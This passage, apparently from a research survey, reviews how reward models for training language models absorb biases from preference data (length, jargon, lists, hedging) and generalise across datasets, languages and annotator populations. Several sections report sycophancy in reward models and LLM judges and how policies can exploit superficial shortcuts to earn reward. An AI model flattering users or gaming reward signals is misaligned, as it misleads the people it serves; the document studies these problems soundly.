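Both methods need a list of features to start from. A sparse autoencoder finds features without one. Each number in a language model's internal representation of a text usually plays a part in many concepts. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each text as a combination of only a few of them:

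$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here v is the original list of numbers, z holds the strength of each feature, and TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offset b to bring the reconstruction v̂ as close to v as possible. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something a person can name. The names are informed guesses, usually generated by a language model from texts in which the feature is strong.

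In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this method to preference data. For each pair of responses, they subtracted one response's embedding from the other's, then trained an autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each pair. They kept a feature only if its description correctly predicted where it would appear in new pairs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding.

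A reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B predicted preferences better than guessing, and these features captured about two thirds of that improvement across seven datasets. In one dataset, 60% of annotators' written explanations also matched at least one feature active in the pair they compared, against 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The method can also be built into a reward model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) placed an autoencoder halfway through a Llama-3 model and computed the reward as a weighted sum of its features. One feature, which had a positive weight, was active in calculations and programming. Another responded to ethical considerations such as privacy. A developer can change one feature's weight without affecting the score of any answer in which that feature is inactive. Ordinary reward models have no such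 readable list of weighted features, so this design doesn't reveal what they reward.

### Whose preference is it?

Suppose annotators chose the answer with more jargon slightly more often than the plainer one. They may like jargon itself, or something that comes with it, such as expertise. Or they may barely care, and the reward model may have turned a weak tendency into a strong one.

Three rates help to tell these apart: how often annotators chose the response with the feature in the training data, how often people choose it when rewriting has isolated the feature, and how often the reward model scores it higher on the same rewrites. If people like the feature itself, they should still choose it when it is isolated. If they like something that accompanies it, their preference should disappear. Exaggeration would show up as a gap between people and the model on the rewrites. Bharadwaj and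 colleagues found the following rates on the rewrites:

| Version with more of the feature | People chose it | Reward models scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | somewhat less than people |

In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The preference for lists was even stronger on the rewrites.

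Annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data, but people mostly rejected jargon when it was the only difference between two responses. The training choices probably reflected something else about technical answers. The reward models scored the version with jargon higher slightly less than half the time, so they didn't favour jargon, but their scores also didn't reflect people's dislike of jargon that adds nothing.

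Asking people why they made their choices can help with such cases. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ran two experiments with about 450 people each. They translated a model's inferences into plain language and let participants correct them, which improved predictions of the participants' other choices.

On length, the reward models leaned one way and people the other, so the models were not just exaggerating a human preference. Over all five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive for the models, but the difference in sign matters more than the ratio. For length and vagueness, the correlation with annotators' choices in the training sample was close to the one on the rewrites, so the sample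 contains no strong human preference that the models could have copied. The cause could lie elsewhere in the training data or in the base model.

These rates alone don't establish that reward models exaggerate people's preferences. If 65.5% of annotators prefer a list, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the list a reward that is higher by ln(0.655/0.345), about 0.64. When nothing else differs, a reward model with exactly that gap scores the list higher every time, so its rate is 100% even though it matches the annotators' preferences. A fair test would compare the model's predicted probabilities with the share of individual people who chose each version. This doesn't explain the results for length and jargon, where a faithful model's rate would have moved towards 0%.

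People and reward models can also have similar overall rates but choose differently on individual pairs. On agreement with the user, their choices differed on 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 50% for two unrelated coin tosses. On jargon, their choices differed on more than 50% of pairs, compared with about 49% for unrelated choices made at the two rates in the table. The models apparently could not predict which uses of jargon people would accept.

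### Length bias has changed direction

Those reward models learned from a dataset released in 2024. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scores answers on correctness should rank the padded correct answer above the wrong one as often as it does the shorter correct answer.

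All five reward models showed a length bias, but not in the same direction. The oldest, an OpenAssistant model, was no better than chance at picking the correct answer when the answers were of similar length, yet it often preferred the padded correct answer to the short wrong one. Several newer models more often preferred the short wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

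### Sounding sure and agreeing

Fein and colleagues also added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. This reduced the reward models' accuracy on correct answers by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge, although the hedged answer would serve a reader better.

Reward models may have learned this from preference data. In Anthropic's dataset, Movva and colleagues found that responses expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question had a win rate 14 points lower. In Reddit data, definite, unqualified answers had a win rate 8 points higher. They suspect that Anthropic's annotators wanted a useful answer where one was possible, but that a reward model could learn to avoid all uncertainty. Fein and colleagues judge the models against an ideal ordering based on correctness, so their result can't show whether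 people would have made the same mistake.

The evidence that reward models favour agreement is mixed. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues connected preference training with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for it with questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The reward models chose the more agreeable answer no more often than people did. Three general-purpose language models judging the same pairs of answers chose it 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who use such models instead of annotators to judge answers may therefore introduce a bias that the annotators didn't have.

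The rewriter had instructions not to exaggerate, so this tested mild validation. Fein and colleagues report that sycophancy persists in current reward models and is harder to remove than a bias towards length or certainty.

### Datasets that contradict each other

Some features raise a response's chances of being preferred in one dataset and lower them in another. The strongest preference that Movva and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which had a win rate 31 points lower. In most of these cases, the refusal was appropriate and the other response was unsafe. Anthropic's annotators, by contrast, tended to reject responses that went along with violent or illegal requests, which had a win rate 14 points lower.

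The datasets also differ on tone. A flippant joke makes a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in Anthropic's data. Chatbot Arena users strongly prefer an informal tone. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about contentious subjects, dislike of an informal tone was the largest effect among the features compared. Reddit users prefer a critical stance, while annotators for the Community Alignment dataset prefer responses that avoid one.

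Suppose a reward model is trained on two such datasets. In one, 60% of people prefer the joking answer, but only 40% do in the other, which is three times as large. If the model can't tell from the text which dataset a pair came from, it learns from the combined share of 45%, and the fitted reward for joking is ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20. This matches neither group, since training on each dataset separately would give +0.41 and −0.41. Which group prevails depends on the size of each dataset, which may depend on little more than what was free to download.

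If the prompts differ enough, the network can learn to reward jokes under Reddit posts and penalise them in Anthropic-style conversations. It can then fit both datasets, but its score for a joke under a new prompt depends on which dataset the prompt resembles. Movva and colleagues conjecture that mixing conflicting data will either cancel preferences out or influence models in unexpected ways.

Researchers tested the effect of reversing one preference within a single dataset. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena picked the right response in only 8.9% of the safety cases on RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%. The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the comparisons where the anti-refusal feature was strongest. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark changed by no more than the margin of error.

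With this correction, the developer overruled the annotators, who did prefer the unsafe answers. In the Community Alignment data, responses that stressed sustainability had a 34-point lower win rate, though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. They may not have disliked sustainability itself, since the examples suggest that it was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still penalise sustainability in answers to a question about how to heat a house with less pollution.

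### Is a preference for style a bias?

Style is arguably part of what people want. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and in the Community Alignment data, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points. A reward model that ignored formatting would misrepresent those annotators' preferences.

Style may account for most of what a model learns from some preference data. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used a method similar to DPO to train an add-on to Google's Gemma models that could influence them only through the features of a sparse autoencoder. In the smaller model, switching off the add-on's changes to style features, such as list formatting and punctuation, raised the preference loss from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off its changes to features for honesty, safety and ethics raised it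 only to 2.63. The pattern was weaker in the larger model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the others. However, a reward model had labelled the comparisons, so the result may partly reflect how much that model rewards style.

The objection holds for lists, where reward models and people agree. It is much weaker for length and jargon, because people mostly rejected longer or more jargon-heavy answers when nothing else differed. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature may make people notice it, which could explain why the rewrites and the training data gave different results. A reader might be impressed by jargon when skimming but dislike it on closer reading. The developer then has to decide which reaction the score should represent.

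Even the preference for lists isn't universal. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs, and annotators were more divided on this than on any other feature measured. A language model trained to maximise a single score for everyone would give these people bullet points too.

### Removing a bias

One remedy is to add comparisons that contradict the shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to only the rejected response. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes along with a few hundred ordinary comparisons.

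On average, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. It fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The 3-point fall for length is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 test pairs. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeing with the user, but these changes are also within the margin of error.

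The direction of the last two changes makes sense because the added feature always appears in the rejected response, so each training step lowers its weight. That helps if the model overvalues the feature, but people like lists, and the models already valued them about as much as people do. A developer who wanted the model to ignore a feature could add it to preferred and rejected responses equally often. To match people's taste, the developer would need to know how often people choose responses with the feature.

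Fein and colleagues correct the reward model without retraining it. They take the network's last internal representation, h, for padded and concise versions of the same answers, and subtract the average for the concise ones from the average for the padded ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that stands for padding. The correction removes this direction before the last layer computes the reward:

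$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the length bias in both directions. Applying the same method to hedged and plain answers reduced the penalty for uncertainty. After the correction, the reward models preferred plain wording on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording where they hadn't. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly. The method was not effective against sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models, which suggests that neither corresponds to a single direction.

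Other methods use data to find which biases to correct. *BiasReducer* (2026) checks which features the scores depend on in a new dataset and edits the reward model's last layer accordingly. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which doesn't rely on a fixed list of biases, identified six suspected shortcuts from 50 pairs of responses, including prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Training three reward models on data targeting these shortcuts improved their results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy.

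Stable benchmark accuracy offers only limited reassurance, because benchmarks can contain the same shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for superficial features that give away the right response. In the safety cases, an apologetic refusal was an almost perfect sign of the right response. Length and formatting were the strongest clues in another part, and Markdown headers helped to identify factual answers. A reward model could keep its score by relying on such clues and lose points if it stopped. Part of the safety gain from swapping labels in the Chatbot Arena data could therefore come from rewarding refusals in general.

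There is less evidence from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the corrected reward models with human votes on the rewritten pairs, but they didn't ask people to rate an assistant trained with them. The correction could perform well on those pairs and still leave the assistant another way to earn reward. Fein and colleagues point out that superficial features in preference data are correlated with quality and with one another, so removing one may only redirect the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this its central claim about corrections that target a single feature. For example, if padding no longer earns reward, training may favour confident wording or headings instead.

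## How well does the score carry over to new tasks and new kinds of answer?

A reward model's preference for confident wording does little harm as long as confident answers are usually better. They may no longer be better when the model scores prompts or responses unlike those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. Researchers study distribution shift by training a reward model on one set of comparisons and measuring its pairwise accuracy on another. How to interpret the result depends on how the two sets differ.

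| Test comparisons | What changes | What high accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training dataset | Only the individual prompts and responses | The model learned this dataset's preferences, including any shortcuts that predict them |
| Another dataset with the same stated aim | Prompts, response style, annotators and instructions | It learned something that both datasets reward |
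| A new domain or language | The subject or language, and often the knowledge needed to judge | The learned criteria still apply, and the model can apply them |
| New responses to familiar prompts | The policy that wrote the responses | It can score another policy's writing |
| Reworded prompts | Only the phrasing of the request | Its scores depend on the request's meaning more than its wording |

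Low accuracy on a new dataset may mean that the reward model generalized poorly from its training, or that the people who labelled the new data want something different. A reward model that learned Reddit users' taste for jokes perfectly would still misjudge jokes in Anthropic's data. Training another reward model on the new dataset helps by showing how well any model can predict its labels.

### The same aim, a different dataset

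Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. The helpfulness datasets were HelpSteer3-Preference, half of Anthropic's data, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. The harmlessness datasets were the other half of Anthropic's data, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. The researchers trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on all three datasets with the same aim.

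Le and colleagues also tested what happens when the judge is weaker than the model it trains, as people may be when an assistant's answers become too hard for them to assess. They trained a small reward model on the original labels for half of a dataset, then used it to relabel the other half. They trained a larger reward model on those weak labels. They did this with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and with Qwen models of 1.7 and 8 billion. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on original labels.

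The tables give the larger Llama model's accuracy in percent. Each cell lists the results for original labels, weak labels, and weak labels with representation anchoring, in that order. Representation anchoring limits changes to the model's internal representations.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 75.7 / 77.6 | 61.0 / 54.4 / 61.2 | 73.5 / 68.7 / 71.8 |
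| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 / 68.9 / 66.3 | 72.6 / 72.6 / 72.9 | 71.5 / 70.5 / 71.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 70.3 / 70.5 | 64.7 / 62.7 / 66.6 | 77.3 / 76.7 / 77.8 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 73.1 / 73.4 | 92.6 / 92.7 / 93.4 | 90.2 / 88.5 / 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.2 / 65.0 | 89.3 / 90.8 / 91.4 | 81.2 / 79.2 / 81.6 |
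| RAIL | 70.2 / 71.1 / 71.2 | 96.5 / 95.7 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 90.2 / 90.7 |

On the dataset that supplied the training pairs, using weak labels lowered accuracy by only about one point on average across both model families. The larger model usually scored higher than the small model that had labelled its training data. Results on the other datasets were much less stable. When trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels, the larger Llama model scored 1.7 points higher than the small model on HelpSteer3, but it reached only 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, close to guessing. When trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, it scored 3.1 points higher than the small model on that dataset but tied with it on RAIL.

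The harmlessness results also show why raw accuracies can mislead. A model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was right 73% of the time on that data but 93% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF, because PKU-SafeRLHF's test labels are easier to predict. Oddly, with both Llama and Qwen, models trained on RAIL predicted those labels better than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The reason may be that PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels are noisier than its test labels, though the accuracies alone can't confirm this.

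### Weak labels or a different dataset?

Write A(S, T) for the accuracy on dataset T of a model trained on the original labels of dataset S, and A_w(S, T) for the accuracy after training on weak labels. The shortfall from a model trained directly on T then splits into two parts:

$$A(T,T) - A_w(S,T) = \underbrace{A(T,T) - A(S,T)}_{\text{change of dataset}} + \underbrace{A(S,T) - A_w(S,T)}_{\text{weak labels}}$$

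When the Llama model moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data, the shortfall was 18.22 points, with 11.66 due to the change of dataset and 6.56 to the weak labels. Over all pairs of datasets and both model families, the average shortfall was 6.37 points, with 5.22 due to the change of dataset and 1.15 to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall would therefore have occurred with the original labels too.

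The average hides a large difference between the two aims. In the full table, changing datasets lowers accuracy by 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness, though the odd PKU-SafeRLHF results reduce the harmlessness figure.

The cause of this loss is harder to identify because the datasets differ in several ways. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens, while Anthropic's average 56. The HelpSteer3 models were trained on about 8,900 pairs, and the models for Anthropic's helpfulness data on about 57,700. The datasets also used different judges, who worked under different instructions. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these factors. Some of the loss may also come from real disagreement about what counts as helpful, which better training on the source dataset shouldn't remove.

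### Staying close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset replaces broadly useful features from pretraining with features that only work for that dataset. Representation anchoring discourages this. During training, they keep a frozen copy of the starting model and penalise the distance between its final-layer representations and those of the model in training:

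$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}} + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{a,b\}} \frac{1}{|y|\,d} \sum_{t \in y} \lVert h_t - h_t^{0} \rVert^2$$

Here a and b are the two responses, and |y| is a response's length in tokens. For each token, h is a list of d numbers in the model being trained, and h⁰ is the corresponding list in the frozen copy. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Le and colleagues used 0.0001. Stronger penalties generally lowered accuracy on both the source dataset and the others, because they kept the model from adapting enough.

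Anchoring reduced the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points, and removed most of the shortfall caused by weak labels. The biggest gain was for the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Stopping training early or training fewer weights gave smaller gains. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked better than anchoring did on UltraFeedback, but much worse on Anthropic's data.

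In the opposite direction, from Anthropic's helpfulness data to HelpSteer3, the method lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 68.9% to 66.3%. It also lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen model, trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's data, from 59.4%, the same as its small teacher's score, to 56.8%. Changing the penalty's strength or the anchored layer didn't fix this. With the original HelpSteer3 labels, the larger model reached only 58.4%. Neither better labels nor a larger model helped, which suggests that the two datasets reflect partly different preferences.

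### When the prompt states the preference

A single score can still serve people with different tastes if they say what they want in their prompts. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models respond to such differences. Zhou and Li took prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety and had language models write four responses to each, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each set of responses, language models then wrote four new prompts, each describing a situation that suited only one of the responses, and paraphrased each new prompt twice. This produced 1,097 sets, each with four responses and twelve prompts.

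In one set, the question is what armed robbery is. The reward model should rank a terse, formal definition first if the prompt comes from somebody preparing legal documents, and a long, casual explanation first if it comes from somebody planning a safety workshop for teenagers.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time. It would pick the right response for one prompt in four and get half of all pairwise comparisons right, the same as guessing. Among the 24 reward models and scoring methods that Zhou and Li tested, the best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, and the best accuracy at picking from all four responses was 49.27%. So the models did use the prompt, but even the best of them ranked a response written for a different situation first about half the time.

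Paraphrasing the prompt often changed the ranking. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which had the best pairwise accuracy, ranked all four responses in the same order across the three wordings in 58% of cases. A 235-billion-parameter language model, asked to write out a ranking, picked the right response about as often but gave the same order in only 16% of cases.

Language models wrote the prompts and responses in *RMGAP*, and the label for each pair comes from how it was constructed. Other language models checked the sets, and people inspected a fifth of them. The benchmark therefore tests whether a reward model can identify a preference expressed in the prompt, not whether its scores match the choices of surveyed people. Real users may leave out the details that make one style clearly right in these prompts.

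### Translated comparisons

Researchers usually test transfer between languages by translating existing comparisons and keeping their labels. *M-RewardBench* (2024) did this in 23 languages and found that accuracy fell by up to 13% compared with English. Better translations led to better results, so part of the drop came from poor translation. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer Skywork reward model does better across languages than the models in the earlier study, so the 2024 figures are no longer a good guide to the strongest systems.

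In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), reward models trained on 86,000 English comparisons were generally more accurate in four other languages than models trained on a machine translation of the same data into the language being tested. The advantage was clearest on reasoning, and errors in the translated data could explain some of it. The English-trained models also preserved more of the variety in the base model's representations, which fits the idea behind anchoring.

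Translating everything into English before scoring carries the same risk. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports unreliable scores for translated responses and instead uses the implicit reward of an English-trained DPO model. That reward was higher for the preferred response in 71% of English pairs, 69% of French, 67% of German, 62% of Russian and 61% of Spanish.

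When the labels come from English, these tests measure whether the score still matches those labels in another language. A Korean reader might prefer a different answer from the one marked as better in English.

### Responses from another policy

A reward model also has to score new kinds of response during RLHF, because training changes how the policy responds. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues tested the effect of new responses separately from the effect of new prompts. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, then tested them on UltraFeedback prompts with responses from two versions of a Llama 3 model, one before and one after further preference training. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using UltraFeedback's procedure. They also trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news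 articles.

One study compared ordinary reward models with the implicit reward from DPO. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, neither had an advantage, with the ordinary reward model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. DPO's accuracy on those datasets was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst, and it was lower whether the tests used new responses or new prompts. The models had 2 to 7 billion parameters and worked in English.

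This may be due to how DPO computes its implicit reward, which adds up how far training raised or lowered the probability of each token. The reward therefore depends on the policy's ability to write that kind of text as well as its ability to recognise a good answer. A good answer in a style that training hardly affected may receive little reward.

On *RMGAP*, an ordinary reward model from the Tulu 3 family had a pairwise accuracy of 62.7%, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward of a DPO model with the same backbone. These results concern DPO models used to score responses, and a DPO model can write good answers without scoring other answers reliably. The difference matters when a developer uses the score to label new data. Lin and colleagues trained a small Gemma assistant in repeated rounds, using either an ordinary or an implicit reward to choose between its new responses. After two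 rounds, the assistant's answers beat GPT-4's in 13.9% of comparisons when it was trained with the ordinary reward and 11.1% when it was trained with the implicit one, according to an automated test that corrects for length.

### Specialised answers and long tasks

On an unfamiliar subject, a reward model may have learned the right criterion but lack the knowledge to apply it. For example, it may have learned from annotators to prefer accurate medical answers without knowing enough medicine to recognise them. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built test pairs from Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical material. They had a language model answer each question with and without the relevant document, and labelled the answer written with the document as better. A Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters agreed with these labels in 49.5% of pairs, no better than chance.

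Training on 27,000 answer pairs raised the accuracy of RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to judge responses, from 54.2% to 68.0%. Hu and colleagues' own model, which learned to look up evidence before choosing, reached 91.3%. Missing knowledge therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. But the training pairs were made in the same way as the test pairs, so the models could also have learned to recognise the style of an answer written with a document at hand.

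When an agent plans a trip or repairs a spreadsheet, each of its many steps can look sensible while the plan as a whole fails. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces a benchmark of comparisons between complete records of an agent's work, including its reasoning, tool use and results. Checking one tool call at a time would miss a mistake that only matters ten steps later. The comparisons cover refusing unsafe requests, handling irrelevant tools, complex planning and recovering from errors. *PRMB* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks mostly contain short exchanges, and extends testing to long counselling conversations, where a reply may be good or bad because of something the client said much earlier.

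### Does training on more domains help?

Training on more domains should help if they share criteria, because the same features then earn reward in each. Hu and colleagues trained a model only on their specialised pairs, and it still scored 77.7% on RewardBench's general comparisons, close to the 78.5% of a competing 7-billion-parameter model trained on 420,000 examples. The English comparisons that improved judgements of Chinese reasoning are another example of this transfer.

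Domains can also interfere with each other, as helpfulness and harmlessness did in Bai and colleagues' experiments. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained separate reward models on five sources: summaries, answers based on web searches, OpenAssistant conversations, and Anthropic's two sets. Training on one source could reduce accuracy on the others, and the model trained on harmlessness shifted its scores in a different direction from the rest. When they trained models on a mixture of the sources, larger models handled the differences better than smaller ones. Their models had 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, so size may be less of a constraint today, except where the preferred answers to similar prompts differ between sources.

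Simple pooling favours the largest source. Zeng and colleagues adjust the sources' weights at each training step to reduce the part of the update that is specific to individual sources and keep the part they share. This made the predicted probabilities more accurate. But it can't settle a real conflict between sources, because a model trained to reward what they have in common will leave out preferences that only one of them contains.

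### Why benchmark accuracy can mislead

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes this test harder by taking about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from real users' unpublished conversations and, in most parts, asking the model to find the one right response among four. Five parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

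Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best one in the published results averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as writing an answer without the letter "u". High scores on RewardBench 2 don't always carry over to other tests with four options. The Skywork model that averaged 78.4% on it picked the right style only 49.2% of the time on *RMGAP*.

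Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure where in the ranking the errors fall. Suppose a prompt has a good, a fair and a poor response. One reward model ranks them fair, good, poor, and another ranks them good, poor, fair. Both get two of the three pairs right, but a developer who keeps the top response gets a fair answer from the first and a good one from the second. In Le and colleagues' test of picking the best of four UltraFeedback responses, two reward models had pairwise accuracies of 70.5% and 70.7%, but the first picked the best response 47.1% of the time and the second 45.2%.

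Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. A reward model that scores the better response 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 1 higher, although the second pushes the policy towards that response much more strongly.

Experiments with trained assistants confirm that a reward model with a higher benchmark score can produce a worse assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on reasoning, likewise concludes that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in training or in selecting answers. Malik and colleagues found a closer connection for their own benchmark. Its scores correlated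 strongly with performance when the reward model chose among finished responses, and were a useful but more limited guide to performance in RLHF.

The connection is weaker in RLHF partly because the right reward model depends on the policy, the model being trained. Malik and colleagues found that results can get much worse when the reward model and the policy are built on different families of base models, even if the reward model has a high benchmark score. Public rankings don't account for which assistant a reward model will train, so a developer may have to train the intended assistant with several reward models and have people compare the results.

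## Does the score hold for people who were not asked?

If people are to compare finished assistants, the developer has to decide which people to ask. Halpern and colleagues define win rates over the whole target population, but a developer's data only give them for whoever took the annotation job. Suppose the population divides into groups. Write p_g for the share of group g that prefers response A to response B, a_g for the group's share of annotators and u_g for its share of users. If the annotators are typical of their groups, then

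$$P_{\text{users}} - P_{\text{annotators}} = \sum_g (u_g - a_g)\,p_g$$

The difference is zero if annotators and users have the same mix of groups, or if every group has the same win rate. An unrepresentative set of annotators therefore does harm only on questions on which the groups disagree.

### Who the annotators were

InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues tested applicants before hiring them, partly on how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. This test removes careless applicants, but also careful ones whose preferences differ from the researchers'.

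*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data come from 115 people, 28 of whom supplied most of the judgements. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset had 28 annotators.

Researchers built two later datasets to reach more people. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They chose 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to match each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses on a slider, but were not told what counted as a good response. They all spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

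The second is Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers told annotators to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value. They removed more than 350 annotators for failing attention tests or other quality checks, rather than for disagreeing with the researchers. The instructions were in English even for people judging answers in Hindi, so the dataset leaves out people who speak no English.

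| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

### How much do people and countries differ?

Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to rank 21 language models, and the ranking depended on who did the rating. One model rose seven places when only participants in Africa counted, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third fell four in the United States. Some of this variation is chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. No model pleased everyone, and when American participants saw the most popular one next to three others picked at random, they chose it 45% of the time, compared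 with the 25% expected by chance.

They also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Smaller panels more often chose a model that the wider population rated lower, and all-male panels tended to choose models that served everyone else less well. A panel of 100 white Americans appeared to do better for the American population on average than a representative panel of 100, but it did worse for people who weren't white, which a developer who checks only the average could miss.

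In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues used the polling company YouGov to recruit 3,000 people in each of the same five countries, matched to the national population. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help talking to a mother, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers had selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. Most prompts used one of two scales from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

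Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on two scales. In all five countries, people spread widely around the middle of both scales, and the distributions looked much alike. The same scales explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but that survey covers subjects like God and abortion, while these prompts were mostly about daily life.

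Some of the spread within countries must be due to chance. The main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts used one of the two scales, so a typical American's score on each scale is based on about three choices. If people had picked at random among the three selected answers, their scores would also have centred on the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have chosen for reasons other than their values.

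The excluded choices show a clearer difference between countries. Italians picked the default answer 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. With four answers to choose from, even the Indian figure is above chance, but the default suited Americans much better. Translation could explain part of the difference.

### What demographics explain

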